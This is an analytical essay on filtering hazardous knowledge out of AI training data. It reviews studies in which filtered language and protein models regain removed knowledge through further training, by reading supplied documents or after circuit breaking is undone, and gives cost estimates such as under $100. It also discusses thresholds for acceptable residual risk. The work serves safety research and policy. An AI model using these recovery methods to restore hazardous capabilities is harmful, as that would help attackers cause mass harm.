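A filter that removes every statement of a fact may still leave clues that together reveal it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether models can combine such clues. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of the distance or direction between known cities and five places with labels such as "City 50337". No statement gave a place's real name, and every known city was at least 2,000 km from it. After training, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, though not every time.

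The team had similar results with coins and arithmetic. Models trained only on single coin flips could tell whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs could often write down the function that linked them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the team compared them. But the models failed to learn some functions, and smaller models were unreliable on complicated patterns.

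Later work found more inferences of this kind. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts from earlier training to draw conclusions about later data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that learned to write insecure code and then said its code was insecure, without being trained to say so. Another model learned to give 19th-century bird names and began to behave as if it lived in that century.

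Rebuilding a filtered field would be harder than any of this. GPT-3.5 had already been trained on a great deal of text about Paris and only had to connect the city with a new label, whereas a filter removes most of the training text about a subject. GPT-3.5 was also given about 5,000 clues for each city, which is unusually many.

Models can even fail to combine two facts they have learned. A model may have learned who wrote a novel and where that writer was born, and still be unable to answer where the novel's author was born. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews several studies of this gap. In some, the model retrieved the linking fact (here, the writer's name) internally, but its later layers often didn't use it. The task is easier for a model that writes out its reasoning, because the linking fact is then in the text it works from. Treutlein and colleagues didn't allow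 written reasoning, so their results probably understate what a current model could infer.

How well a model can infer missing technical knowledge probably depends on the kind of fact. A model that knows enough physics can calculate how long a stone takes to fall from a tower, even if no document gives the answer. Physics is much less help in identifying which of fifty similar alloys resists rust best, because people learned that by testing them. A filter should therefore remain effective against inference longer when the hazardous knowledge consists of experimental results than when it follows from general principles. No one seems to have tested this directly on a large filtered language model.

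O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish knowledge from tendencies. When earlier teams filtered toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be toxic without precise knowledge, while precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

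Maiwald and colleagues measured how much a protein model could regain after they had trained it without viral proteins. They trained it further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed. This closed 63% of the gap between the filtered model and the original unfiltered one in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, and 33% of the gap on a separate set of 16 viral tests. However, the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered model stayed well behind it.

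Maiwald and colleagues also found little transfer between families of viruses. When they removed only some families from the training data, performance fell mostly on those families. The models seem to need data from a family to predict its proteins well.

### Reading it in a document

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well a filtered model can use a dangerous document that someone gives it. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers on proxy knowledge. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone with the abstract. The filtered models scored at or not far above chance in closed-book tests, but they did well when they received the abstract with the question.

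One concern is that a filtered model with a search tool could look up the knowledge that was removed. O'Brien and colleagues argue that such a model would give an attacker limited help, because a person who can search for a page can also read it. Their test supports this argument for a single abstract, since a non-expert given the abstract would also have found the questions easy. The test shows that filtered models can find an answer in a passage, but not that they would help an attacker more than the passage alone.

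O'Brien and colleagues' reply is weaker when the task involves many documents. The papers in their collection average about 6,200 tokens, so a model with a million-token context window could read about 160 of them at once. A person might need weeks to read that much and might not understand it. A model can also translate a paper, explain it in simpler words and apply it to the user's problem. The reply dates from 2025, and models that search, read and write code with little supervision have since become much more capable.

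Filtering still makes more work for the attacker. A novice using a filtered model has to find the right documents or rely on the model to find them, whereas an unfiltered model can supply the next question to ask. A model with little knowledge of a field may also search it badly and use poor sources. Nobody seems to have measured how much this slows attackers down. A useful experiment would give filtered and unfiltered models the same search tool and a long research task on proxy knowledge, then compare the results.

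A developer can't control what text users give a model they have downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried adding circuit breaking, a form of later training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Filtered models with circuit breaking often failed to answer even when given the abstract. The combination also resisted several other attacks better than either safeguard alone. But no model the team tested withstood further training followed by an open-book test.

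### Training it back in

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether users of a downloaded model could train the knowledge back in. They trained their filtered models on two passes through the 24,453 proxy papers in the WMDP collection, which took about 10,000 training steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and 305 million tokens. They report that the models resisted relearning the knowledge throughout, and that this was over ten times more training than earlier safeguards had withstood.

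Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking on an unfiltered model, although the articles were not about the removed subject. The unfiltered model must have kept most of the knowledge in its weights, and circuit breaking had only made it hard to reach. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores on proxy knowledge, which is good evidence that they lacked the knowledge and that an attacker would need relevant text to restore it.

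Filtering's advantage over other safeguards can be much smaller. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford compared their filtered medical models with an unfiltered one that had gone through unlearning (later training meant to remove knowledge). At the largest size, the model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much medical text to recover as the unlearned one, while the model with the stricter token filter needed 13 times as much. They measured how well the models predicted medical papers, not how well they answered questions about them.

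Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a run of ten thousand steps takes about ten hours on a single H200, a chip used for training AI models. At $5 an hour, that is $50. They conclude that an attacker who already had suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. That figure may be too low for a full recovery, because O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as still resistant when the runs ended.

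A higher computing bill would hardly change the conclusion, since a run ten times as long would cost about $500. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to train for 100 steps could almost certainly continue for thousands more. But the model would probably learn less each time it saw the same papers, so an attacker might need new documents as well as more computing.

### What recovery costs in protein models

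Knowing how well a model would have done without the filter helps us judge how hard it is to recover the filtered knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues had this baseline because they trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the same protein models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and the models learn by predicting hidden letters in these strings. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on about 315 billion tokens each.

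The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms, or 4.8% of the database entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11%. In models with 650 million weights, the widest filter did about 1.6 times as much damage to predictions of viral proteins as the narrowest, although it removed roughly 42 times as many entries. The extra breadth mattered more in larger models.

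Maiwald and colleagues tested the models in three ways. First, the models had to predict hidden amino acids. Second, they had to rank mutations by their effect on a protein, and the team compared the ranking with laboratory results. Third, the team used the models' internal activity to predict which distant parts of a folded protein touch.

Filtering did more damage to larger models on all three tests, as it had in language models. On the mutation test, it had no statistically significant effect on models with up to 150 million weights. It lowered the correlation with laboratory results by 0.068 at 650 million weights and by 0.124 at 3 billion, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On the folding test, accuracy for viral proteins fell by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million weights and by 2.8 at 3 billion.

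The team then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins that the filter had removed, until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. The table prices this at $4 an hour for an H100, another AI chip:

| Model size | Cost to recover prediction of hidden amino acids | Cost to recover prediction of mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million weights | about $1 to $1.50 | under $0.50 |
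| 650 million weights | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion weights | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

The middle column is for the group of viral proteins that took longest to recover. The two smallest models recovered for less than 15 cents. Costs are ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals.

Restoring the largest model took an estimated 0.2% to 0.4% of the computing used to train it, based on a common rule of thumb of six calculations per weight per token. At 650 million weights, recovery made predictions of non-viral proteins slightly worse, by less than a tenth of the improvement on viral ones. The restored models also responded to later training on laboratory measurements almost exactly as unfiltered models did, so the recovery extended beyond the tests used to measure it.

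Maiwald and colleagues suggest that recovery cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. This is possible, but the last two rows of the table are weak evidence for it. The 3-billion-weight model uses 4.1 times as much computing per token as the 650-million-weight one. Dividing its cost by 4.1 gives $11 to $19, a range that includes the smaller model's cost. Most of the increase could therefore come from the higher cost of training a larger model on each token, not from a need for more viral data. The rise between 150 million and 650 million weights is too big to explain this way.

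The study has other limits. The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, all with the same design. They also stopped training earlier than the developers of the original ESM-2 models did, while the filter's effect was still growing. Models that look up related proteins while they work might lose less from filtering, for the same reason that language models do well on open-book tests. The tests measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, and no accepted method converts that into a risk of harm.

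### Evo 2 and ESM3

Developers of biological models already use data filtering as a safeguard. Evo 2 is an openly available model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, to avoid spreading the ability to design viruses that cause human disease. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed viral sequences, as well as proteins belonging to listed dangerous agents and toxins. They also stopped the model from following prompts about viruses and toxins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the exclusions made ESM3-open much worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins but had little effect on its predictions for other proteins.

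Two teams tested how well the exclusion in Evo 2 lasts. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained the model further on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans. It became much better at predicting those genomes but only slightly better at predicting 12 others that the team had held back. On those 12, it was not significantly better than a version trained on viruses that infect bacteria. On a practical prediction task about a virus it had never seen, the retrained model scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A specialised public tool scored 0.8, so an attacker would have little reason to use Evo 2 for that task.

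Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, measured how far recovery spreads from the viruses in the training data to their relatives. After less than an hour of training on one H100, the model predicted a virus it had not seen about as well as ordinary DNA, provided that the training data included close relatives. Recovery hardly spread to more distant relatives. A longer run reduced the model's uncertainty by about 20% in one case and made no significant difference in another. This agrees with the weak transfer found by Maiwald and colleagues. Leaving out a single dangerous virus therefore protects poorly if close relatives are easy to obtain, but leaving out a whole family should work better.

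Wei and colleagues also found that filtering had removed less than it seemed. In a direct test, Evo 2 was almost useless at ranking mutations in human viruses, with a correlation of 0.03. After about 29 hours of further training on an H100, this rose to 0.16, close to the score of a model trained without filtering. Even before that training, the team could use laboratory measurements to extract predictions from the model's internal activity that were about as good as those from the unfiltered model. Some of that success comes from the measurements, but a developer who looks only at a filtered model's direct answers can underestimate what it can do.

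Neither team had an unfiltered version of Evo 2, so they couldn't say what share of the lost ability came back.

### Is data the real obstacle?

If computing is this cheap, filtering protects a model mainly when the attacker lacks data or skill. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the bottleneck. They point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, about 4,000 times the estimated price of one training run. That comparison overstates the difficulty of getting data, because the $200,000 also paid for test questions and datasets on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting training data might cost tens of thousands of dollars. They think truly hazardous material would be harder to collect than proxy papers, but they say nobody fully understands how the quality of such a dataset affects recovery.

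*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) estimates that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, cost about $1 million to train. The public database it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work.

But data that was expensive to produce can be free to download. Most viral protein sequences are public, so Maiwald and colleagues did not include the cost of finding them in their estimate. Many of the documents that a pretraining filter removes are also freely available, since they came from the web and are still there. Data is an obstacle only when it is unpublished, when its owners restrict access, or when only an expert can pick out the useful part.

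Attackers' lack of skill may not protect filtered models for long. Righetti and colleagues report that an AI engineer with no biology background, helped by a coding agent, largely repeated Black and colleagues' result in one weekend for about $760. They think the risk from Evo 2 itself is low, because better public models exist for the tasks that matter most. An AI engineer is also far from a typical novice, but coding agents are getting better at supplying some of the expertise the engineer contributed.

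The people most able to restore a filtered model may also need it least, because someone who can choose the right papers and judge the retrained model's answers probably knows the field already. Filtering should do more to stop people who have neither the documents nor the training to recognise them. It does less if a skilled person restores the model and shares it, since others can then download the result without repeating the work.

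Restricting access to data would help with both problems. Maiwald and colleagues find the weak transfer between viral families encouraging because withholding new data on one dangerous family could keep models poor at predicting it. Restricting access can't help with data that people have already copied.

### Can developers make recovery slower?

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi tried to make a filtered model slower to relearn what it had lost. They filtered medical documents from the corpus, then used some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting medical text. The researchers then trained each finished model on medical papers and counted how many tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model could:

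| Model size | Document filtering alone | Stricter token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million weights | 130,000 | 160,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million weights | 120,000 | 180,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million weights | 120,000 | 180,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion weights | 100,000 | 230,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the largest model size, recovering the knowledge took more than 20 times as much text after suppression as after document filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. Suppression did little harm to general performance, though it reduced performance in biology somewhat more than document filtering did. If the advantage kept growing up to the sizes that developers release, suppression would be a valuable addition to filtering.

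The absolute amounts are tiny, however. If medical papers are about as long as the proxy papers in O'Brien and colleagues' collection, 100,000 tokens is about 16 papers and 2.09 million is about 340. Training a model of this size on 340 papers would cost a few cents in computing. The suppressed model's advantage also depends on the test. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the training and tested on medical questions, the suppressed model was no better protected than one with token filtering.

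Differences in testing probably explain much of why 16 papers could undo a filter when O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 24,453. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their distinctive style and structure before it learns much medicine, but answering a question about a particular fact requires knowing that fact. Recovery measured by text prediction is therefore likely to look faster than recovery of useful knowledge, and a developer should report both.

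The table also suggests that size alone doesn't make document filtering harder to undo in language models. As the models grew ninefold, the amount of text needed for recovery stayed almost constant or fell slightly. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less text relative to their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models. Part of the disagreement arises because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, so the same amount of recovery text was a smaller share of the original training text.

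*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a model with no trace of the removed data may relearn it quickly, and that O'Brien and colleagues' results may owe little to the filtering itself. This doesn't imply that the filtered models kept the knowledge, and the test with Wikipedia articles is still good evidence that they didn't. But a developer who has shown that a filter removed the knowledge still has to test how quickly the model can relearn it.

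## What remaining risk should count as acceptable?

Privacy regulators accept a small chance that someone will identify a patient from released data, provided the data's owner has justified that risk for the particular release. Developers could reason about filtered models in the same way, but they can't use the same numerical thresholds, because a privacy failure usually exposes one person, while a single success with a biological weapon could kill thousands. The best standard for a filtered model is probably a limit on how much risk its release adds once the developer has accounted for every safeguard.

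### A checklist or an expert

American hospitals can choose between two methods of de-identifying patient records. One, Safe Harbor, requires that 18 categories of identifiers "are removed". It makes no allowance for misses, so a hospital whose software leaves 2% of the names in its notes has not, strictly speaking, complied. The rule does tolerate some risk from information outside those categories, which the hospital may keep unless it knows that someone could use it to identify a patient.

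The other method measures risk directly. An expert must determine that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify someone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. Recall isn't part of this test, which concerns whether someone could trace the patient.

HHS gives no number for "very small" because the same data can be safe in one setting and risky in another. The risk depends partly on what an attacker would have to pay. In HHS's example, voter lists were free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same details could be riskier for patients in North Carolina. The risk depends even more on how detailed the data is. The combination of full birth date, sex and postal code, which identified Governor Weld, is unique for most Americans, but the combination of birth year,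 sex and the first three digits of the postal code is unique for only about 0.04%.

HHS acknowledges that both methods leave a risk that is "not zero". Some experts put an expiry date on their findings because computing power and public data keep growing. Once a finding expires, an expert should look again before the hospital releases more data. Expiry does not recall data the hospital has already shared, and the privacy rule does not limit how people use properly de-identified data.

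HHS also says that a dataset's usefulness has no bearing on whether it meets the standard. If cleaning makes the data useless, the hospital can look for a better method.

### The 9% threshold

Drug regulators in Europe and Canada do suggest a numerical limit on the risk that clinical trial participants could be re-identified. They publish the clinical reports that companies submit when seeking approval for a medicine, and those reports can contain details about individual participants. The European Medicines Agency (2016) recommended a threshold of 0.09, meaning at most a 9% chance of re-identification. Its *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024), which also cover Canadian submissions, still encourage companies to use this threshold.

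The usual calculation is simple. If *k* people share the same combination of indirect identifiers, an attacker who picks one of them at random has a 1/*k* chance of being right. Suppose that three participants are 52-year-old women from Denmark. The risk for each is 33%. If the company replaces the exact age with "50 to 59" and the country with "northern Europe", the group might grow to 11, and the risk would fall to about 9%. In Health Canada's *Public Release of Clinical Information*, a group of 11 is the target that corresponds to 0.09. (A strict reader would want 12, since 1/11 is slightly more than 0.09.)

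The nine per cent limit that regulators call very small is stricter than it sounds. The European agency advises companies to apply it to the participant at greatest risk, so most of the others should be safer. It is also close to a worst case for that participant, whose real risk is lower if no one tries to identify them. Health Canada multiplies the risk in the data by the risk from the setting, but it makes no reduction for the setting of a public release because nobody controls who reads the reports.

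Not everyone would accept the figure. El Emam and colleagues wrote in 2006 that no threshold had general support. They argued that anything above 1% would be unacceptable because even 1% could expose many people if the database were large, about 1,000 for 100,000 records. Their 1% was the chance that an attacker could match a randomly chosen person, so it isn't directly comparable with a limit for the worst record.

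The threshold also covers only indirect identifiers. Health Canada assumes that a direct identifier, such as a name, carries a 100% risk, and it expects companies to remove or replace every one. A developer can't cite the 9% as a precedent for leaving 9% of hazardous documents in a corpus, because documents that state hazardous knowledge outright are more like names. Indirect identifiers are more like component facts, which become dangerous only in combination.

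The threshold is less strict in practice than it looks, because companies may justify a different one and also choose the population in which they count matching people. If three participants match in one trial but 40 match across all similar trials, counting across all the trials lowers the calculated risk from 33% to 2.5% without any change to the report. Using the larger population is reasonable when an attacker wouldn't know which trial somebody joined, but it also gives companies an easy way to meet the threshold.

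Many companies did not calculate the risk at all. The European Medicines Agency's *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070* covers 29 submissions for medicines that were neither generic nor for rare diseases. In 26 of them, the company judged the risk in words such as "low", and only two submissions included a calculation. According to the agency's *Summary of changes to the 'External guidance'* (2025), companies must now complete a standard report form, and risk assessment is the preferred method. They must report the risk before cleaning, the target and the residual risk, and attest to their answers.

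### What an intruder is reasonably likely to do

Under European privacy law, whether a person counts as identifiable depends on an attacker's practical options. Recital 26 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an explanatory passage in the law, limits these to "means reasonably likely to be used". The assessment must consider cost, time and the available technology, including how it is developing.

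The UK kept this test after leaving the European Union. Its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains how to apply it. In the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the aim is to make identification "sufficiently remote", and an organisation need not guard against purely hypothetical attacks. As a method becomes cheaper and easier, though, the organisation has to take it more seriously. Data can therefore stop being anonymous although nobody has changed a word of it. (The ICO has had this guidance under review since a new data law came into force in June 2025.)

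The ICO recommends starting with a "motivated intruder" test, which checks whether a determined person could identify someone from the data. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes this intruder as reasonably competent, with access to the internet, libraries and public documents, and willing to make enquiries. The temporary worker whom Sweeney hired to identify hospital patients fits the description well. An organisation can run the test by hiring someone similar and giving them the data. This shows whether a real attempt succeeds, which a recall figure can't, but the result depends heavily on who makes the attempt.

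Developers could copy this for models, but an ordinary competent person is too weak an opponent to assume for a model that anyone can download. If one expert restores the missing knowledge and posts the result online, everybody else can use it without any expertise. "Reasonably likely" is also too lenient a test for mass harm, since an unlikely attack can account for most of the total risk if it would kill enough people.

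### When one success is the whole loss

The following two examples use invented numbers. In the first, a hospital publishes 10,000 records, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of re-identification. In the second, ten people seriously try to use a downloadable model to make a weapon. Each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of succeeding because of the model's help, and one success would kill 100,000 people.

| | Hospital records | Downloadable model |
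|---|---|---|
| Chances for something to go wrong | 10,000 | 10 |
| Probability each time | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Probability of at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Harm from one failure | One patient exposed | 100,000 deaths |
| Average harm | One patient exposed | 100 deaths |

The hospital will probably expose at least one patient, but the risk to each is 900 times lower than the European threshold, and the records may help researchers treat many others. The model will almost certainly cause no deaths, but the expected number of deaths is 100. To lower that number to one, the developer would have to cut the probability per attempt to one in a million.

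The average also doesn't show how different the two outcomes are. A hospital that exposes one patient can compensate that person and clean its next release better. The model causes either no deaths or 100,000, and the developer can't use the disaster to improve the release that caused it. If the developer applied the 9% threshold to each attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 61%.

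Privacy thresholds work because they cap the chance that any one record is exposed, and society can absorb a few failures. Only the practices around the threshold transfer to models, such as stating who the attacker is, recording the reasoning and setting a review date. Developers still need a quantity to measure, and there are at least four candidates.

### A minimum recall

A regulator could require a filter to catch a set share of hazardous documents, say 98%. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist would barely pass on their own test documents, but nobody knows whether it would pass on ordinary web pages. The small classifier that Chen and colleagues chose at Anthropic might fail, since its reported score guarantees only that it catches at least about 89% of hazardous documents.

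Even a filter with excellent recall might not protect much. In the protein study by Maiwald and colleagues, database labels identified the viral entries, so recall against those labels must have been close to 100%. Yet less than $80 of computing restored what the largest model had lost, because the removed data was still available.

A recall requirement would also be easy to game. Suppose a test contains 1,000 hazardous documents, including 30 from a small branch of research that the filter misses completely. If it catches all the others, its recall is 97%. The developer could then add 500 hazardous papers that are easy to catch and report 98%, although the filter still misses the whole branch. A developer could also pass without manipulating the test by deleting huge amounts of harmless science, so the requirement would need a limit on how much harmless material the filter removes.

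An outside auditor could check recall without seeing the corpus. The auditor would write or collect test documents, run them through the developer's filter and count how many it removed. This wouldn't show how common each kind of document is in the real corpus, but it would stop the developer from choosing the test. The auditor would have to keep the list of misses private, since an attacker could use it to find out what the model may still have learned.

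### Closed-book scores at chance

Testing the finished model avoids the problem of counting documents. If the model can't answer questions about proxy knowledge better than chance, it apparently learned very little from the documents the filter missed.

By this standard, all three of O'Brien and colleagues' filters passed on the completion test but failed on multiple choice, where their models scored around 35%. Shortcuts in the questions may explain much of that failure. Anthropic's filtered model failed more clearly relative to its unfiltered version, keeping two-thirds of that version's advantage over guessing. Rathi and Radford's medical filters passed on exam questions, although the models could still sometimes answer correctly in free text.

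"At chance" needs a precise definition, because a small test makes it easy to pass. With 100 four-choice questions, the margin of error around 25% is about 8.5 points, so a score of 33% would still count as chance. A fairer rule would require the top of the margin to fall below some limit, such as 28%. On O'Brien and colleagues' 1,076 completion questions, that would change the verdict:

| Filter | Score | Top of 95% margin | Below 28%? |
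|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 24.4% | 27.0% | Yes |
| Weak | 26.8% | 29.4% | No |
| Weakest | 25.7% | 28.3% | No |

The two failures mean only that the test was too small to rule out that those models know more than the one trained with the strong filter. Maiwald and colleagues met a stricter standard when they showed that filtering had not meaningfully changed results for other proteins. They tested whether any change was smaller than a margin they had set, instead of treating the failure to find a change as evidence that there was none. Developers should hold their evidence of safety to the same standard.

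Averages can also hide large differences between viral families. Viral filtering lowered the largest protein model's average score for predicting mutation effects by 0.124, but the drop was 0.342 for retroviruses and only 0.018 for another family, which had nine sets of measurements.

A developer could also pass by hiding the knowledge with circuit breaking, which training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid. An evaluator should therefore test the model before circuit breaking, or repeat the test after further training on harmless data. Knowing how an unfiltered version would score also helps, because a small model may score at chance on a hard test even without a filter.

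This is the easiest of the four standards for outsiders to check. Anyone can test a downloadable model, and a developer can give evaluators access to a model it keeps on its own servers. The questions should be private and new, because a filter built around a public test may remove only the documents that the test covers. Even then, the test doesn't measure what the model can do with a document that a user supplies.

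### A recovery cost above the alternatives

Under the closest equivalent of the European test, a filter would be good enough if restoring the knowledge to the model cost more than a specified adversary would pay to get the same help elsewhere.

How much remaining risk is acceptable depends greatly on the adversary. Undoing the effect of O'Brien and colleagues' filter might cost under $100 for someone who already has suitable papers and can train a language model, but tens of thousands of dollars for someone who has to assemble the papers.

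Acceptable risk depends just as much on what else an attacker could use. O'Brien and colleagues note that their models are weaker than existing open-weight models of similar size, so an attacker would have little reason to restore the filtered knowledge to one of them. The filtered models easily meet this standard, but they would do so with hardly any filtering. The protein models also meet it, because anyone can download the original ESM-2 models, which were not filtered this way.

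For the largest protein model, recovery took 0.2% to 0.4% of the computing used in training. At that rate, a filtered model that was better than everything else available would fail the test if an attacker's only alternative were to train an equivalent model from the beginning, because restoring the filtered one would save more than 99% of the computing.

The judgment that a remaining risk is acceptable can also change within months. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. A filter might withhold a capability that no downloadable model has today, but matter much less once another developer releases a model that has it. This is a good reason to put a date on the judgment, as some privacy experts do with theirs.

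Developers could make an attack look harder than it is by assuming an unskilled adversary or by stopping their own attack too soon. Every successful attack gives an upper limit on the effort required, because somebody may find an easier one. A failed attack gives much weaker evidence. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that tests like theirs can only give a lower bound on how badly a model might behave.

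One person can put the filtered-out knowledge back into a downloadable model for everybody else, so the relevant adversary is the most capable person who might be willing to share the result.

Independent teams could check the computing cost of a downloadable model quite cheaply. It is harder to check what a particular adversary would pay, or what help they could get elsewhere. Governments probably know more about that than developers do, but may be unable to publish it.

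### A limit on added risk

A regulator could instead limit how much a release, with all its safeguards in place, increases the chance of mass harm. That increase is what people actually care about. Estimates of it would use recall, closed-book scores and recovery costs as evidence.

Health Canada multiplies the data's risk by the setting's risk, which gives a rough template. Suppose a filter leaves 10% of the added risk, and monitoring, refusals and account bans leave 1% of what remains. If the safeguards work independently, together they leave 0.1%. A person who downloads the weights can bypass the monitoring and bans and remove the refusals with a little training, so only the filter still reduces the risk, and 10% of the added risk remains.

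Real safeguards are unlikely to be independent. Someone skilled enough to get around a monitor may also know which papers to give the model, so attackers who get past one safeguard would be better than average at getting past the next. The true figure would then be higher than 0.1%. Calculating the product is still useful because it requires the developer to state how much each safeguard contributes and which attackers it is supposed to stop.

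The remaining risk from O'Brien and colleagues' models would probably be acceptable, mainly because better models were already available. The protein models are also unlikely to add much risk, because the original ESM-2 models were already available. Nobody outside the companies could judge whether the risk from the leading commercial models is acceptable, because the developers don't publish enough about their filters to show how much of the risk reduction comes from filtering.

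This standard has a serious weakness in its baseline. If every developer compares its release only with what is already available, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Twenty releases that each raise the risk by 5% would multiply it by about 2.7. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a certain date or by setting a limit for the whole industry.

Checking the estimate would require access to the model, knowledge of its safeguards and information about who might misuse it. A government evaluator could have all of these but would still need a good deal of judgement, which makes the standard harder to enforce than a test score. It still seems the right one to aim for, because a developer can meet any of the other three standards while releasing a model that makes mass harm much more likely.

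### How developers and governments word it

Developers have mostly described danger in terms of what a model can do. O'Brien and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's 2025 warning about a "critical capability level" for helping novices, and OpenAI's precautionary decision to treat ChatGPT Agent as "high capability" in biology and chemistry.

Such wording is clearer about when a developer should add protection than about how much risk may remain afterwards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 addressed the remaining risk by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Like "very small" and "sufficiently remote", that phrase sets no numerical limit. But an American hospital that relies on an expert must show the analysis to its regulator on request, while OpenAI itself judges whether it has met its framework.

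The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Those that sign the safety chapter define their own criteria, usually as tiers of model capability, and must justify them and allow a safety margin. The code lists filtering of training data as an example of a safeguard, but doesn't specify how much weight to give it. It also calls for safeguards that withstand attacks such as further training, taking account of how the company releases the model. Given the effort needed to recover filtered knowledge in tests so far, a company that relied on filtering alone would find it hard to show that the remaining risk from a dangerous downloadable model was acceptable.

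Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, helped write both *Deep Ignorance* and the protein study. The protein study concludes that filtering is "moderately effective" but "not durable" against someone with modest computing power and the relevant data. It doesn't establish whether the remaining risk would be acceptable in a particular release, which is a separate decision.

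O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could cite filtering in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. In one kind of safety case, the developer argues that the model is unable to cause the harm, and a filtered model that resists many forms of tampering would be good evidence for that. They think filtering could help even when a developer keeps the weights private, because a model that lacks the knowledge can't reveal it to someone who gets past the other safeguards. For downloadable models, they call filtering and circuit breaking "useful – but not unbreakable".

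### Downloadable models and models on the developer's servers

The European Medicines Agency accepts a higher risk in data that it shares under controls than in data that anyone can read, because security measures and contracts add protection. In the secure environments for clinical text that Ford and colleagues describe, researchers who find a missed identifier usually have to report it, and the data team can then correct the notes.

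A developer that runs a model on its own servers has similar options. It can watch for misuse, block accounts, improve the filter for the next model or withdraw the current one. Users can still paste in dangerous documents, but the developer has a chance to notice. A developer that publishes the weights gives up nearly all of these options. Its licence may forbid misuse, as Health Canada's terms forbid readers to re-identify patients, but that is unlikely to deter someone planning mass murder.

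A filter is therefore most valuable in a downloadable model, where few other safeguards last, but it also has to do much more of the work there. The invented numbers from the earlier example show the difference. Suppose again that ten people try to make a weapon and that one success would kill 100,000. A filter cuts each attempt's chance of success tenfold, while keeping the model on the developer's servers cuts it a hundredfold:

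| Average deaths | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Weights available to download | 1,000 | 100 |
| Model on the developer's servers | 10 | 1 |

In either row, the case for an imperfect filter is very strong, because it prevents nine-tenths of the expected deaths for very little extra computing. Some attackers will get past it, but others will never learn that restoring the model is possible, will lack the papers, or will give up.

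A filter can increase the risk if it changes the developer's decision about release. A company that would have kept the unfiltered model on its servers might decide that the filtered one is safe to publish. The average toll would then rise from 10 to 100, even though the filter worked as well as the company said. In this example, a filter would have to cut the risk a hundredfold to make a downloadable model as safe as an unfiltered one on the company's servers.

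Open release has benefits that the table leaves out. O'Brien and colleagues mention greater transparency, independent research and a wider spread of power. Regulators differ on whether such benefits should affect the threshold. The European Medicines Agency seeks a balance between useful data and low risk, whereas HHS does not loosen its standard for useful data. HHS's approach seems safer when the risk is mass harm, because the developer gets much of the benefit of a release while other people bear most of the risk.

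Before publishing a filtered model, a developer could reduce the risk of overestimating the filter's protection by training the removed knowledge back into a copy, on secure machines, and measuring how much that copy could help an attacker. If the restored copy were still acceptable, the safety of the release wouldn't depend on the filter. Otherwise, the developer would be relying on every attacker to lack the data, skill or desire to restore the knowledge, and it should have to defend that assumption before releasing the weights.
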